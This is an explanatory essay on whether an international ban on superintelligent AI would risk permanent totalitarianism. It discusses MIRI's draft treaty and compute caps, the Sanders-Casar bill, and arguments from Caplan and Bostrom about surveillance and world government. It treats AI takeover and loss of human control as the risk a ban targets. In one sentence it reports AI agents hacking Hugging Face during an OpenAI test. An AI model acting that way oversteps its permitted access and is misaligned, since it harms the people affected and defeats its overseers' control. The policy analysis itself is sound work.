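# Weighing the risk of permanent totalitarianism against the risk of AI catastrophe

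## The two risks and the argument that connects them

An international ban on superintelligent AI would be an enforced agreement among governments that nobody may build AI that outperforms humans at virtually all mental tasks. Supporters want a ban because they think such AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. Critics reply that governments could enforce a ban only through close surveillance and a great concentration of power, which could lead to a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow. The two sides disagree about how likely each of these irreversible disasters is, how much a ban would change the odds, and how bad each disaster would be.

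The critics argue that a ban on superintelligence has to be worldwide, because a ban in one country achieves little if another country builds it anyway. Enforcing a worldwide ban requires someone with the power to detect and stop violations, and whoever holds that power may turn it to other uses or lose it to someone who will. If that power covers the whole world, they say, no free country remains outside to defeat a totalitarian regime, shelter its dissidents or show its subjects a better life. Versions of this argument predate the campaign for an AI ban. The economist Bryan Caplan made one about world government in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later weighed global surveillance as a protection against dangerous inventions.

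### The terms

An AI catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI systems. The fear starts from how engineers build these systems. Instead of writing the behavior line by line, they train a model on large amounts of data and compute (processing power, counted in operations), and they mostly cannot read the inner workings of the result. Andrea Miotti, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that researchers understand perhaps three percent of what happens inside AI models. Miotti, who founded ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, concludes that no technical solution in sight would keep humans in control of systems vastly more capable than themselves. Other researchers think the problem is hard but solvable, and their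 estimates of the danger differ widely.

Campaigners and lawmakers define superintelligence differently, and the definition determines whom a ban would bind. Miotti means fully autonomous systems that could overpower a country's security institutions. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in the US Congress in September 2026 is broader. According to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, and any system capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a libertarian criticism of the bill, AI already in use has the traits that the sponsors want to prohibit. If that is right, enforcement would reach many more people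 than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

Totalitarianism, as in Stalin's Soviet Union and Hitler's Germany, is rule that seeks to control all of life through ideology, surveillance and mass violence. An ordinary autocrat, such as Franco in the later decades of his rule, monopolizes political power and punishes challengers, but mostly tolerates the private lives, faith and business of people who stay out of politics. Showing that a ban would help autocrats is therefore not enough to show that it would bring about totalitarianism.

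Totalitarian lock-in is an even stronger condition, in which a worldwide or nearly worldwide totalitarian order lasts for centuries or longer because nothing is left that could end it. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, uses "stable totalitarianism" to mean much the same thing. A regime that survives for a very long time by luck, with rivals on its borders and conspirators in its army, is not locked in, because it could still be overthrown in any given year.

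### Ord's account of existential catastrophe

The philosopher Toby Ord supplied terms for comparing extinction with tyranny. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and extinction is only one way for that to happen. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts these catastrophes by what becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form", which Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia.

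Ord then divides unrecoverable dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them. In the EA Forum's summary of the scheme, in its entry on dystopia, nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most want a desired one. Totalitarian lock-in is an enforced dystopia, in which a minority imposes its order on everyone else. Ord treats the regimes of Hitler and Stalin as proof of principle, since each became an imperial superpower while keeping extreme control over its citizens. He doubts that either had the means to make its rule truly lasting, and he is unsure that either aimed to rule the whole world. He thinks technology may change this, because AI could monitor in detail everything that happens in public places, both physical and online. The internet and encrypted messages also help rebels, and Ord accepts that the balance might hold or shift toward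 freedom, but he sees a credible chance that it will shift toward control.

In the passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Ord counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if entering it was a crucial turning point that shut off almost all of humanity's potential. It need not last for millions of years or be impossible to escape. When such a regime finally ends, humanity is more likely to fall into extinction or collapse than to fulfill its potential. A dystopia that lasted until some external force destroyed humanity would qualify. One that ended with humanity's chances intact would be "a dark age in our story, but not a true existential catastrophe".

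Some totalitarian lock-ins would not meet this test. Suppose a world regime rules by terror for three hundred years and then falls, leaving enough people, knowledge and resources for a recovery. That would be a totalitarian lock-in and one of the worst things ever to happen, but by Ord's test it would be a dark age. 80,000 Hours accepts that a perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction, or worse, but expects most long-lasting totalitarianism to fall short of perpetual. Extinction caused by AI meets the test outright. Permanent loss of control meets it if the AI systems in charge close off nearly every future that humans would have valued, as people who use the phrase usually assume.

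*Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, objects that defining existential risk by lost value ties the whole field to one group's values. It describes those values as utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist (longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future), and argues that most people do not share them. The objection matters here because two people could agree on every forecast about a five-hundred-year tyranny and still disagree about whether it belongs in the same class as extinction, if one of them cares far more about what might happen in the year 100,000.

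### Comparing a risk with the risk of its remedy

A risk–risk tradeoff is a choice in which an action that lowers one risk raises another. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set out a method for such choices in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a book about health and environmental policy. In their terms, the target risk is the danger a measure is meant to reduce, and the countervailing risk is the danger it may increase. For a ban on superintelligence, the target risk is AI catastrophe and the countervailing risk is totalitarian lock-in.

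*Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) compares regulators with doctors, whose treatments injure some of the patients they are supposed to help ("iatrogenic" means caused by medical care). One of its examples is car airbags. US road-safety officials reported in 1997 that driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. That is about 79 lives saved for every life lost on the driver's side and about five on the passenger's side, where the people killed were children. Adding the figures together would hide both facts. Graham and Wiener therefore compare risks on several factors, which apply to a ban as follows.

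| Factor | What the analyst compares for a ban |
|---|---|
| Probability | How far the ban lowers the chance of AI catastrophe and raises the chance of lock-in |
| Severity | Extinction or lost control, against life under a lasting totalitarian order |
| Certainty | How good the evidence is for each estimate |
| Who bears it | People alive at the time, later generations, and people who would never be born |
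| Timing | How soon each disaster could arrive, and whether there would be time to change course |

The method also classifies side effects by their type and by the people they affect. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of the book, describes four categories. A risk offset reduces the original gain, as would happen if a ban drove developers into secret laboratories with poorer safeguards. Risk substitution creates a different risk for the same people. Risk transfer moves the same kind of harm onto other people, and risk transformation changes both the kind of harm and the people who suffer it. Lock-in looks mainly like substitution, since the people protected from AI would be the people under the regime. But a regime lasting for centuries would mostly oppress people not yet born, which brings it closer to transformation.

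Wiener adds that people who clean up toxic waste sites would face some danger in any other job, so only the difference in danger counts as a risk of the cleanup. By the same reasoning, an analyst should count against a ban only the lock-in risk that it adds, because a totalitarian order could also arise without a ban, perhaps with the help of advanced AI.

Wiener also rejects both "do no harm" as a rule and the opposite habit of ignoring side effects. He recommends maximizing the risk removed minus the risk created, while counting the cost of the analysis itself. If the technology is fixed, a regulator can only trade one protection for another. A weaker airbag, for example, kills fewer children but saves fewer adults. A "smart" airbag would do better on both counts, and Wiener calls such an option "risk-superior".

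Officials often neglect countervailing risks, and Esty relays several of the book's explanations. The harm may fall outside an agency's mandate or on people with no say in the decision, and recent, visible dangers draw attention away from slow ones. An agency whose only job was to stop superintelligence would be prone to all of these problems. Graham and Wiener nevertheless rejected the idea of a "physician king", a single national or international agency with the power to settle every tradeoff. Esty thought them too timid and preferred a small, central group of experts with authority across the US government. Risk experts were therefore arguing over how much power to centralize long before anyone proposed a treaty on superintelligence.

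The airbag officials could count deaths, but no such record exists for permanent totalitarianism or AI catastrophe. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, argues that societies can learn from experience to stop overusing a shared resource, but tend to misperceive and mismanage extreme dangers that seldom or never occur.

### The ban debate in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, supporters of a ban on superintelligence had bills before two legislatures. The campaign's summary, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, puts the extinction risk from AI on a par with nuclear war and says that prohibition can prevent it. In a June article in *Persuasion*, Miotti proposed a treaty whose members would forbid superintelligence at home and use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation against anyone else who tried to build it. He considers this enforceable because one Taiwanese company,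 TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that make them, and satellites can see the largest data centers. He also warns that, within a few years, better algorithms and chips could reduce the resources needed so much that monitoring becomes impossible. The Sanders–Casar bill would prohibit superintelligence permanently, pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In Britain, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026), the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September, and more than 70 members of both houses asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to seek an international agreement during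 the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The government declined to back the bill.

At the United Nations that month, leaders talked more about control and pacing than about prohibition. Aguirre (2026) recounts the week in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after AI agents hacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries that declared that humans must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", as Borenstein reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026), and President Donald Trump then rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Trump's stated reason was that people who warn of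 AI disaster exaggerate, as he thinks they did about the climate, though his phrase also hints at a fear of world power. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, preferred cooperation to either competing or slowing down. Aguirre, who heads the institute, welcomed the speeches but found them insufficient. He asked every country for licensing, liability for AI companies and their executives, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.

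### The questions, in order

Anyone weighing the two risks has to answer these questions, and a careless answer to an early one makes the later answers unreliable.

1. Which ban is under discussion, and what would happen without it? The treaty draft of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit that favors a ban, differs a good deal from the Sanders–Casar bill.
2. By what steps could surveillance against a catastrophe turn into a lasting tyranny?
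3. Do those steps apply to a ban on AI, where inspectors might watch chips and data centers more than people?
4. How much would the ban change the probability of totalitarian lock-in?
5. How much would it change the probability of AI catastrophe?
6. How permanent would each outcome be?
7. How should probability, permanence and severity combine into one judgment, given that people value the far future differently?
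8. Could a different design for the ban lower both risks at once?

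## Choosing which ban to compare with which future

Two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about "a ban" because they have different policies in mind, such as a cap on the largest training runs or a regime of foreign inspectors in laboratories and air strikes on data centers. They may also expect different futures without a ban, such as a reckless race or careful regulation. An analyst therefore has to specify both the ban and the future it would replace before estimating any probability.

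### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In November 2025, four members of its governance team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full text of fifteen articles with commentary. They offer it as an example for negotiators and concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) still uses it as the institute's example of a ban.

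The authors define superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it, they rely on limits on computing power, chips and research that inspectors can check. Anyone who breaks the training limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence. The agreement has no end date, but the authors intend it to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make such systems safe.

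An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, holds most of the power. It acts by consensus, so each of the two has a veto. It sets policy, amends the agreement and appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates the monitoring. Other member governments may suggest amendments, which the council can ignore. When delay would be dangerous, the head of the technical body can immediately change the training limits or the boundaries of forbidden research, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

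An earlier version has the same training limits but a very different governing structure. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives every member state one vote in a conference that elects ten of the council's fifteen members. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other five seats, and most decisions need only a majority. Eight governments could therefore outvote both the United States and China, whereas under the November text no other government can overrule the two when they agree. An estimate of lock-in risk for one version would not apply to the other.

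Governments would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 would have to submit its code and data for review, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission, and the technical body could make exceptions, even above 10^24, for purposes such as medicine or self-driving vehicles. The monitoring would apply to people who train AI models at companies and laboratories. The ceiling is low by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them heavily.

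To enforce the training limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, each government would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, and put it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, the prohibited level. A data center with 100,000 H100s would pass that level in under three hours.

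Owners would keep their chips, and the largest data centers could stay in place. Authorities would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips into larger sites, which the owners could use remotely. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and fit mechanisms that let the Executive Council disable chips from a distance. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. Governments would have 120 days to register and consolidate everything, though the paper's timetable allows two years for the smallest clusters. To find hidden clusters, police and intelligence agencies would search sales records, electricity use and satellite images, interview technicians, and run sting operations against smugglers.

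Chip makers would face the closest scrutiny of any industry. Monitors would follow each AI chip from the factory to its declared site, and any factory they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year.

Someone with a few gaming computers would not have to declare them, although governments would make "reasonable efforts" to notice anyone buying enough chips to build a hidden cluster. This exemption depends on AI research slowing down. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop below one chip within three years to give the same protection, and home computers would eventually be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers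 and think it would be morally undesirable to try, so they propose restricting research instead.

**Research.** Governments would ban or supervise work on more capable general-purpose AI, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. Applied work such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities. The technical body would decide which of the restricted research to ban and which to supervise, and the council could veto its decisions. National agencies would punish violators. A ban on a line of research would also cover funding, teaching and publishing it.

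Here governments would watch individuals. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, follow where former AI developers work and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. How many people this affects depends on whom officials choose to watch. The authors put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, attendance at the leading AI conferences at about 70,000, and the number of people with basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions or tens of millions. They think only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to do the banned research.

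Any member government could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. If the council agreed, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. Since approval takes consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The proposal relies on each power's intelligence services to watch the other, and on whistleblowers, whom governments would protect from retaliation and offer asylum.

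**States that refuse.** Governments outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If one of them pursued superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, then turn to cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes on AI hardware. Any member could take such "Protective Actions" on credible evidence, as a last resort, and the council would review them. Members could not use them to annex territory or change a regime. A country leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still become a target afterwards. In a post about non-members, MIRI's team warns that researchers who move abroad to continue dangerous work risk arrest. It also proposes rewards for joining, such as access to the coalition's computing clusters and help with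 costs for poorer countries.

The authors designed these provisions for the AI of 2025. They judged that running existing models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They say that if models become able to automate a substantial part of AI research, governments will also have to control the use of existing models, which takes more invasive measures. A fair assessment today has to check whether models can already do this. If they can, the ban to assess is harsher than the one in the November 2025 text.

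### Lighter designs and a national bill

An earlier draft treaty, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), sets the same ceiling with far fewer enforcement provisions. It would prohibit AI systems above 10^24 operations and regulate those above 10^21, a tenth of the level at which MIRI's monitoring starts. Governments would report their own large concentrations of advanced chips. Each would police its own companies at first, because an international agency and access for independent investigators would be negotiated later. The treaty would not restrict research or authorize military action. It would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it, and a member could leave on six months' notice without giving up any chips.

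Miotti's text is harsher than MIRI's in one respect, because it would prohibit possessing and using systems above the ceiling as well as developing them. By mid-2025 developers had trained dozens of such models and released many of them for anyone to download. Read literally, the treaty would make copies on private machines illegal.

ControlAI, the campaign Miotti founded, has since proposed a conditional prohibition. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, reject a ban on new data centers in the United States alone. They argue that companies would respond by improving their algorithms, using their existing data centers or building abroad. As evidence of what better algorithms can do, they cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Training it may have cost around $43,000 originally, and training an equivalent now costs around $73. They also call such a ban unilateral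 disarmament, because chips and current AI systems have military and economic uses that rivals would keep exploiting.

Their alternative separates superintelligence from its precursors, the chips, models and techniques needed to build it. They think each country should ban superintelligence without waiting for the others, since a system that nobody controls endangers its own makers. An international agreement would restrict the precursors, taking effect only once a critical mass of countries had joined.

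Leahy and Alfour do not specify a training limit, a governing body, or whom inspectors would watch. They ask for strict mutual verification and for escalating penalties, up to a right of self-defense against countries that pursue superintelligence. Some of the penalties they suggest go further than MIRI's, such as trade sanctions on a country that automates too much of its economy. Their design looks lighter than MIRI's partly because they have not yet specified the intrusive parts.

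The Sanders–Casar bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, needs no treaty because the US Congress could pass it alone. Its definition of superintelligence includes any system that someone could "easily" modify to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A new federal agency would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that evaded the ban would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Abroad, the bill would commit the United States only to seek agreements, work with allies and use measures such as export controls. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, so much of the race could continue under this ban.

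### What could happen without a ban

Scher and colleagues list several rival strategies, including strict licensing, stronger defenses against misuse, a joint global project, and racing ahead while slowing opponents. For a comparison with totalitarian lock-in, the most useful way to distinguish them is by who would end up controlling the most capable AI.

In an unregulated race, companies build more capable systems as fast as money and chips allow. The United States was close to this in September 2026, when Cappelletti reported that Congress had done little to rein in the industry and that Trump was resisting calls for more oversight. Scher and colleagues expect such a race to end with a private company building superintelligence, perhaps in partnership with government agencies. They think between one and ten people might control the system if it obeyed its makers. Leahy and Alfour quote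 an AI company's chief executive who counts AI companies among the groups that might use AI to seize power.

Under national regulation the companies would still compete, but governments would license their work, test their models and block unsafe releases. Regulators, courts and several companies would share power, at least within each country. The Sanders–Casar bill includes similar rules for systems short of superintelligence, requiring federal approval before their release once the pause ended. How far regulation would slow the race depends on whether rival countries adopt it too. Scher and colleagues consider it inadequate even if they do, because regulators know no better than companies how to make superintelligence share human values.

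A government could also take over the race by merging the leading companies' researchers and chips into one secret program, as the United States did with physicists and engineers to build the atomic bomb. A national project might end competition at home and protect the technology from theft. It would also put the most capable AI under the same leaders who command the police and the army. For anyone worried about lock-in, this could be the worst future without a ban, because it concentrates power much as critics fear a ban would.

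Some ban proposals would themselves lead to a central project. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) pairs the compute cap with a multinational consortium for advanced AI, which Miotti presents as a means of democratic oversight. Under his treaty, the future agency could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. MIRI's proposal includes a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for ending its halt. These bans postpone the question of who will control superintelligence, so a full comparison has to include the institution that would eventually build it. The Sanders–Casar prohibition is permanent and has no such stage.

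Governments could also prepare for a ban without imposing one. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends that governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI, and use it later for a coordinated halt. Until that halt, much of the monitoring would already be in place while AI development continued.

### Matching each ban with its alternative

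Only the lock-in risk that a ban adds counts against it, so comparing the ban with a different future can reverse the verdict. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a MIRI-style agreement carried a 5 percent chance of lock-in over the next century. It would add two percentage points of risk if the alternative were a regulated race with a 3 percent chance, but remove three if the alternative were rival national projects with an 8 percent chance. The agreement's effect on the chance of AI catastrophe has to be measured against the same alternative.

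The conditions that would make a ban possible also affect what would happen without it, so an analyst cannot freely choose which future to compare it with. Scher and colleagues think governments would sign their agreement only after leaders understood the danger of extinction. If the talks then failed, such frightened leaders would be unlikely to return to an unregulated race. They would more probably impose strict rules at home, take over their AI companies or sabotage one another's projects. This severe treaty should therefore be compared with a future in which leaders are frightened but have no treaty. Miotti's cap, which two governments could bring into force, is possible in a much calmer world, so the future without it would look more like the present.

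Advocates often compare a well-run ban with the worst kind of AI race. Scher and colleagues come close to this when they answer the charge that their plan would enable authoritarianism. They count safeguards that governments could add to the agreement, such as multilateral control and narrowly defined powers, but assume that a race would have minimal public oversight and put a handful of people in charge. They may be right about both, but they allow for improvement only in the option they favor. Critics make the reverse mistake when they compare a ban run by corrupt officials with a race in which companies behave well and AI stays obedient. A fair comparison matches the likely form of the ban with the likely alternative, and then a bad ban with a bad alternative.

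People also change what they mean by "ban" partway through an argument. In *Persuasion*, Miotti stressed how easily governments could monitor a few chip suppliers and large data centers, though he warned that this would become harder within years. MIRI thinks that monitoring chips will fail unless governments also restrict research. An advocate who cites Miotti to show that a ban would leave private citizens alone, and MIRI to show that it could last for decades, is describing two different bans. Opponents also mix up two bans if they cite MIRI's military provisions against a bill in the British Parliament.

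Evidence of public support can be misread in the same way. According to the 2026 conference version of Scher and colleagues' paper, tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. Their signatures do not show that they would accept foreign auditors in research laboratories.

The table lists the proposed bans from least to most intrusive, judged by how many people and activities governments would have to watch. The placement of ControlAI's proposal is the least certain because its monitoring is undefined.

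| Design | Main restrictions | Who is watched | Who holds the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global compute cap (2023) | No AI systems above 10^24 operations, regulation from 10^21 | AI developers and owners of large chip clusters, and possibly users of prohibited models | National governments, with an agency to follow |
| ControlAI's conditional prohibition | No superintelligence, and limits on its precursors once enough countries join | Countries and AI companies, by methods still undefined | Member governments, under rules still undefined |
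| Sanders–Casar bill (2026) | No superintelligence, and a pause on the most advanced AI until rules exist | AI companies and their staff in the United States | A new US federal agency |
| MIRI's draft agreement (2025) | No training above 10^24 operations, approval from 10^22, and bans on some research | Chip makers, data centers, AI developers and individual researchers | The United States and China, each with a veto |

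## How surveillance built against one catastrophe could lead to lasting tyranny

Before anyone drafted a ban on superintelligence, scholars of global catastrophe worked out the general form of the critics' argument for other dangers, such as engineered diseases, cheap nuclear weapons and climate change. In this argument, a frightening danger leads the public and its leaders to demand emergency powers. Governments use the powers to build a system for monitoring people, and they keep it because the danger never quite passes. Officials find other uses for the system, and eventually a faction captures the government that runs it. If that government rules the whole world, no outside power is left to resist it.

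Lock-in by this route requires all of these steps, so it can be no more likely than the least likely of them. We have a good deal of historical evidence about emergency powers, less about capture, and none about a world government, because nobody has ever formed one.

### Caplan's warning about unification

In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) argued that when governments unite against a common danger, their measures might bring about a greater one, totalitarianism. His chapter appears in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), alongside chapters on threats such as nanotechnology, nuclear war and AI.

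He starts with how totalitarian rule ended or softened in the twentieth century. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and China changed, he argues, largely because freer and richer countries existed beside them. Party officials saw those countries and lost faith in their own system, which is why new leaders so often moderated it. A regime can avoid the comparison by cutting itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But it then stops learning from others and falls behind, until its neighbors can remove it at little risk to themselves.

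A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. It could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its officials and subjects would see no better way of life anywhere. Caplan thinks that a few totalitarian blocs dividing the world between them, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also last longer than the regimes of the twentieth century, though a breakaway state that liberalized could still make the others look bad.

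Caplan expects countries to give up sovereignty in steps, as the members of the European Union have done, rather than be forced into a world government by a conqueror. He thinks that shared dangers push them along. In his example, governments conclude that they cannot negotiate about one environmental problem at a time, so they sign a single broad treaty, put economic pressure on the countries that stay out, and set up a world agency to enforce the rules. Since environmental policy affects the whole economy, the agency ends up running much of its members' domestic policy. Caplan thinks this would make world government substantially more likely, though not inevitable.

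Bostrom, one of the book's editors, suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's separate states do. Caplan replied that a democratic world government would have at least a modest chance of turning totalitarian later, and that if it did, no free country would remain outside it.

Fear also helps would-be totalitarians directly. Communists and Nazis both taught that the world suffered from an intolerable evil and that any means of removing it were justified. Caplan thinks the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement accepts that a grave danger demands great sacrifices. He therefore particularly fears a scenario in which "overblown doomsday worries become the rationale for world government".

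Caplan's argument depends heavily on the alarms being "overblown." He concedes that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. He doubts the alarms because few past problems proved as intolerable as people thought at the time. Countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich, he writes, while countries that waged "total war" on it often choked off growth or starved. This history is much weaker evidence about extinction than about economic policy. People could watch the results of economic policy and change course, but nobody would survive extinction to learn that inaction had been the mistake.

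Caplan thinks political unification adds far more to the risk of lasting tyranny than surveillance does. He thinks better surveillance would help a regime root out dissent but would probably not make it last longer, because the Soviet leaders after Stalin already kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. In his view, secret doubters inside the party bring such regimes down, and cameras do not expose them, so he worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could.

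Bryan Caplan put the chance of a lasting totalitarian world government at 5 percent, a figure that needs separate examination. He did not want readers to panic, and in August 2008 he wrote on the blog Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that crusades against global warming and asteroids would end in totalitarianism.

The technology investor Peter Thiel has applied a similar argument to AI. According to New Humanist, a British magazine, he was among the first to warn that regulating AI out of fear could do more harm than good. In 2025 he put the warning in religious terms, describing an Antichrist who gains power over the world by promising safety from disasters such as runaway AI. The magazine points out that Thiel has invested in AI companies from Palantir to OpenAI and so has reason to dislike regulation. It still takes the worry seriously, because frightened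 democracies do adopt emergency powers.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered surveillance and world government as ways for civilization to survive if one of its own inventions made mass destruction easy.

Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion, by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, governments would have to confiscate glass and batteries, reward informers, raid homes and perhaps execute offenders on the spot, and they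 would still lose many cities.

His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is the present state of the world, in which

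- governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things;
- no institution can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake;
- people's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

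The remedy depends on the kind of black ball. If almost anyone could cause mass destruction, governments would need policing good enough to intercept nearly every attempt. If the danger came from governments, for example because a new weapon favored striking first, watching citizens would do little good and might make wars worse. The world would then need an authority able to compel governments. Some inventions would require both intensive policing and a global authority. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its people, perhaps out of respect for privacy, would endanger everyone else.

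Bostrom illustrates the policing with a vignette called the High-tech Panopticon, after the prison design in which a guard can see every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones facing every direction. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. When something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station, who can question the wearer over an audio link or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In a note, Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name on purpose, as a reminder of how someone could misuse the system.

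He thinks such a system may soon be affordable. If the cost fell to around $140 a person each year, governments could monitor everyone in the world for less than 1 percent of world output, or about $1.1 trillion a year for the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019. He adds that the system would probably save money overall, because police could use it against ordinary crime and governments could then spend less on courts and prisons. The saving therefore depends on using the system for something other than the purpose that justified it. A finance ministry would have a reason to widen its use from the first day, even if nobody in the government wanted more power.

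In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom concludes that there is a pro tanto reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason in their favor that other reasons may outweigh. The reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance", though readers often take the paper as a proposal to build the Panopticon. He also lists serious costs. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose itself on every part of life, and make people timid. A world government would be a single point of failure. If an ideology or interest group captured it, the regime might never allow the experiments that could show a better way.

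Bostrom also discusses a compromise in which governments build the surveillance system in advance but leave most of it switched off. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that police could activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the rule for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would be available to any later government that wanted to use them. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building it creates a risk "even if one does not intend for the key to be turned". He thinks technical safeguards could reduce the danger, and that waiting for a black ball to appear might leave too little time to build the system.

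### What governments do with emergency powers

Researchers can study the first steps of the argument, from fear to emergency powers to abuse, because emergencies are common. According to Bjørnskov and Voigt, who study the economics of constitutions, at least 137 countries had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. In their book *State of Emergency*, they report that nine in ten constitutions provide for one, and that half of the governments with such provisions used them during the Covid pandemic.

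Governments also break their own emergency rules fairly often. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classified 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, about 13 percent. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to violate the constitution. Unlawful emergencies followed political turmoil more often than natural disasters. Among 97 emergencies that responded to domestic events, unlawful ones were more common where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency. Violations were also more common where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration, perhaps because governments in a hurry had one more rule they could break.

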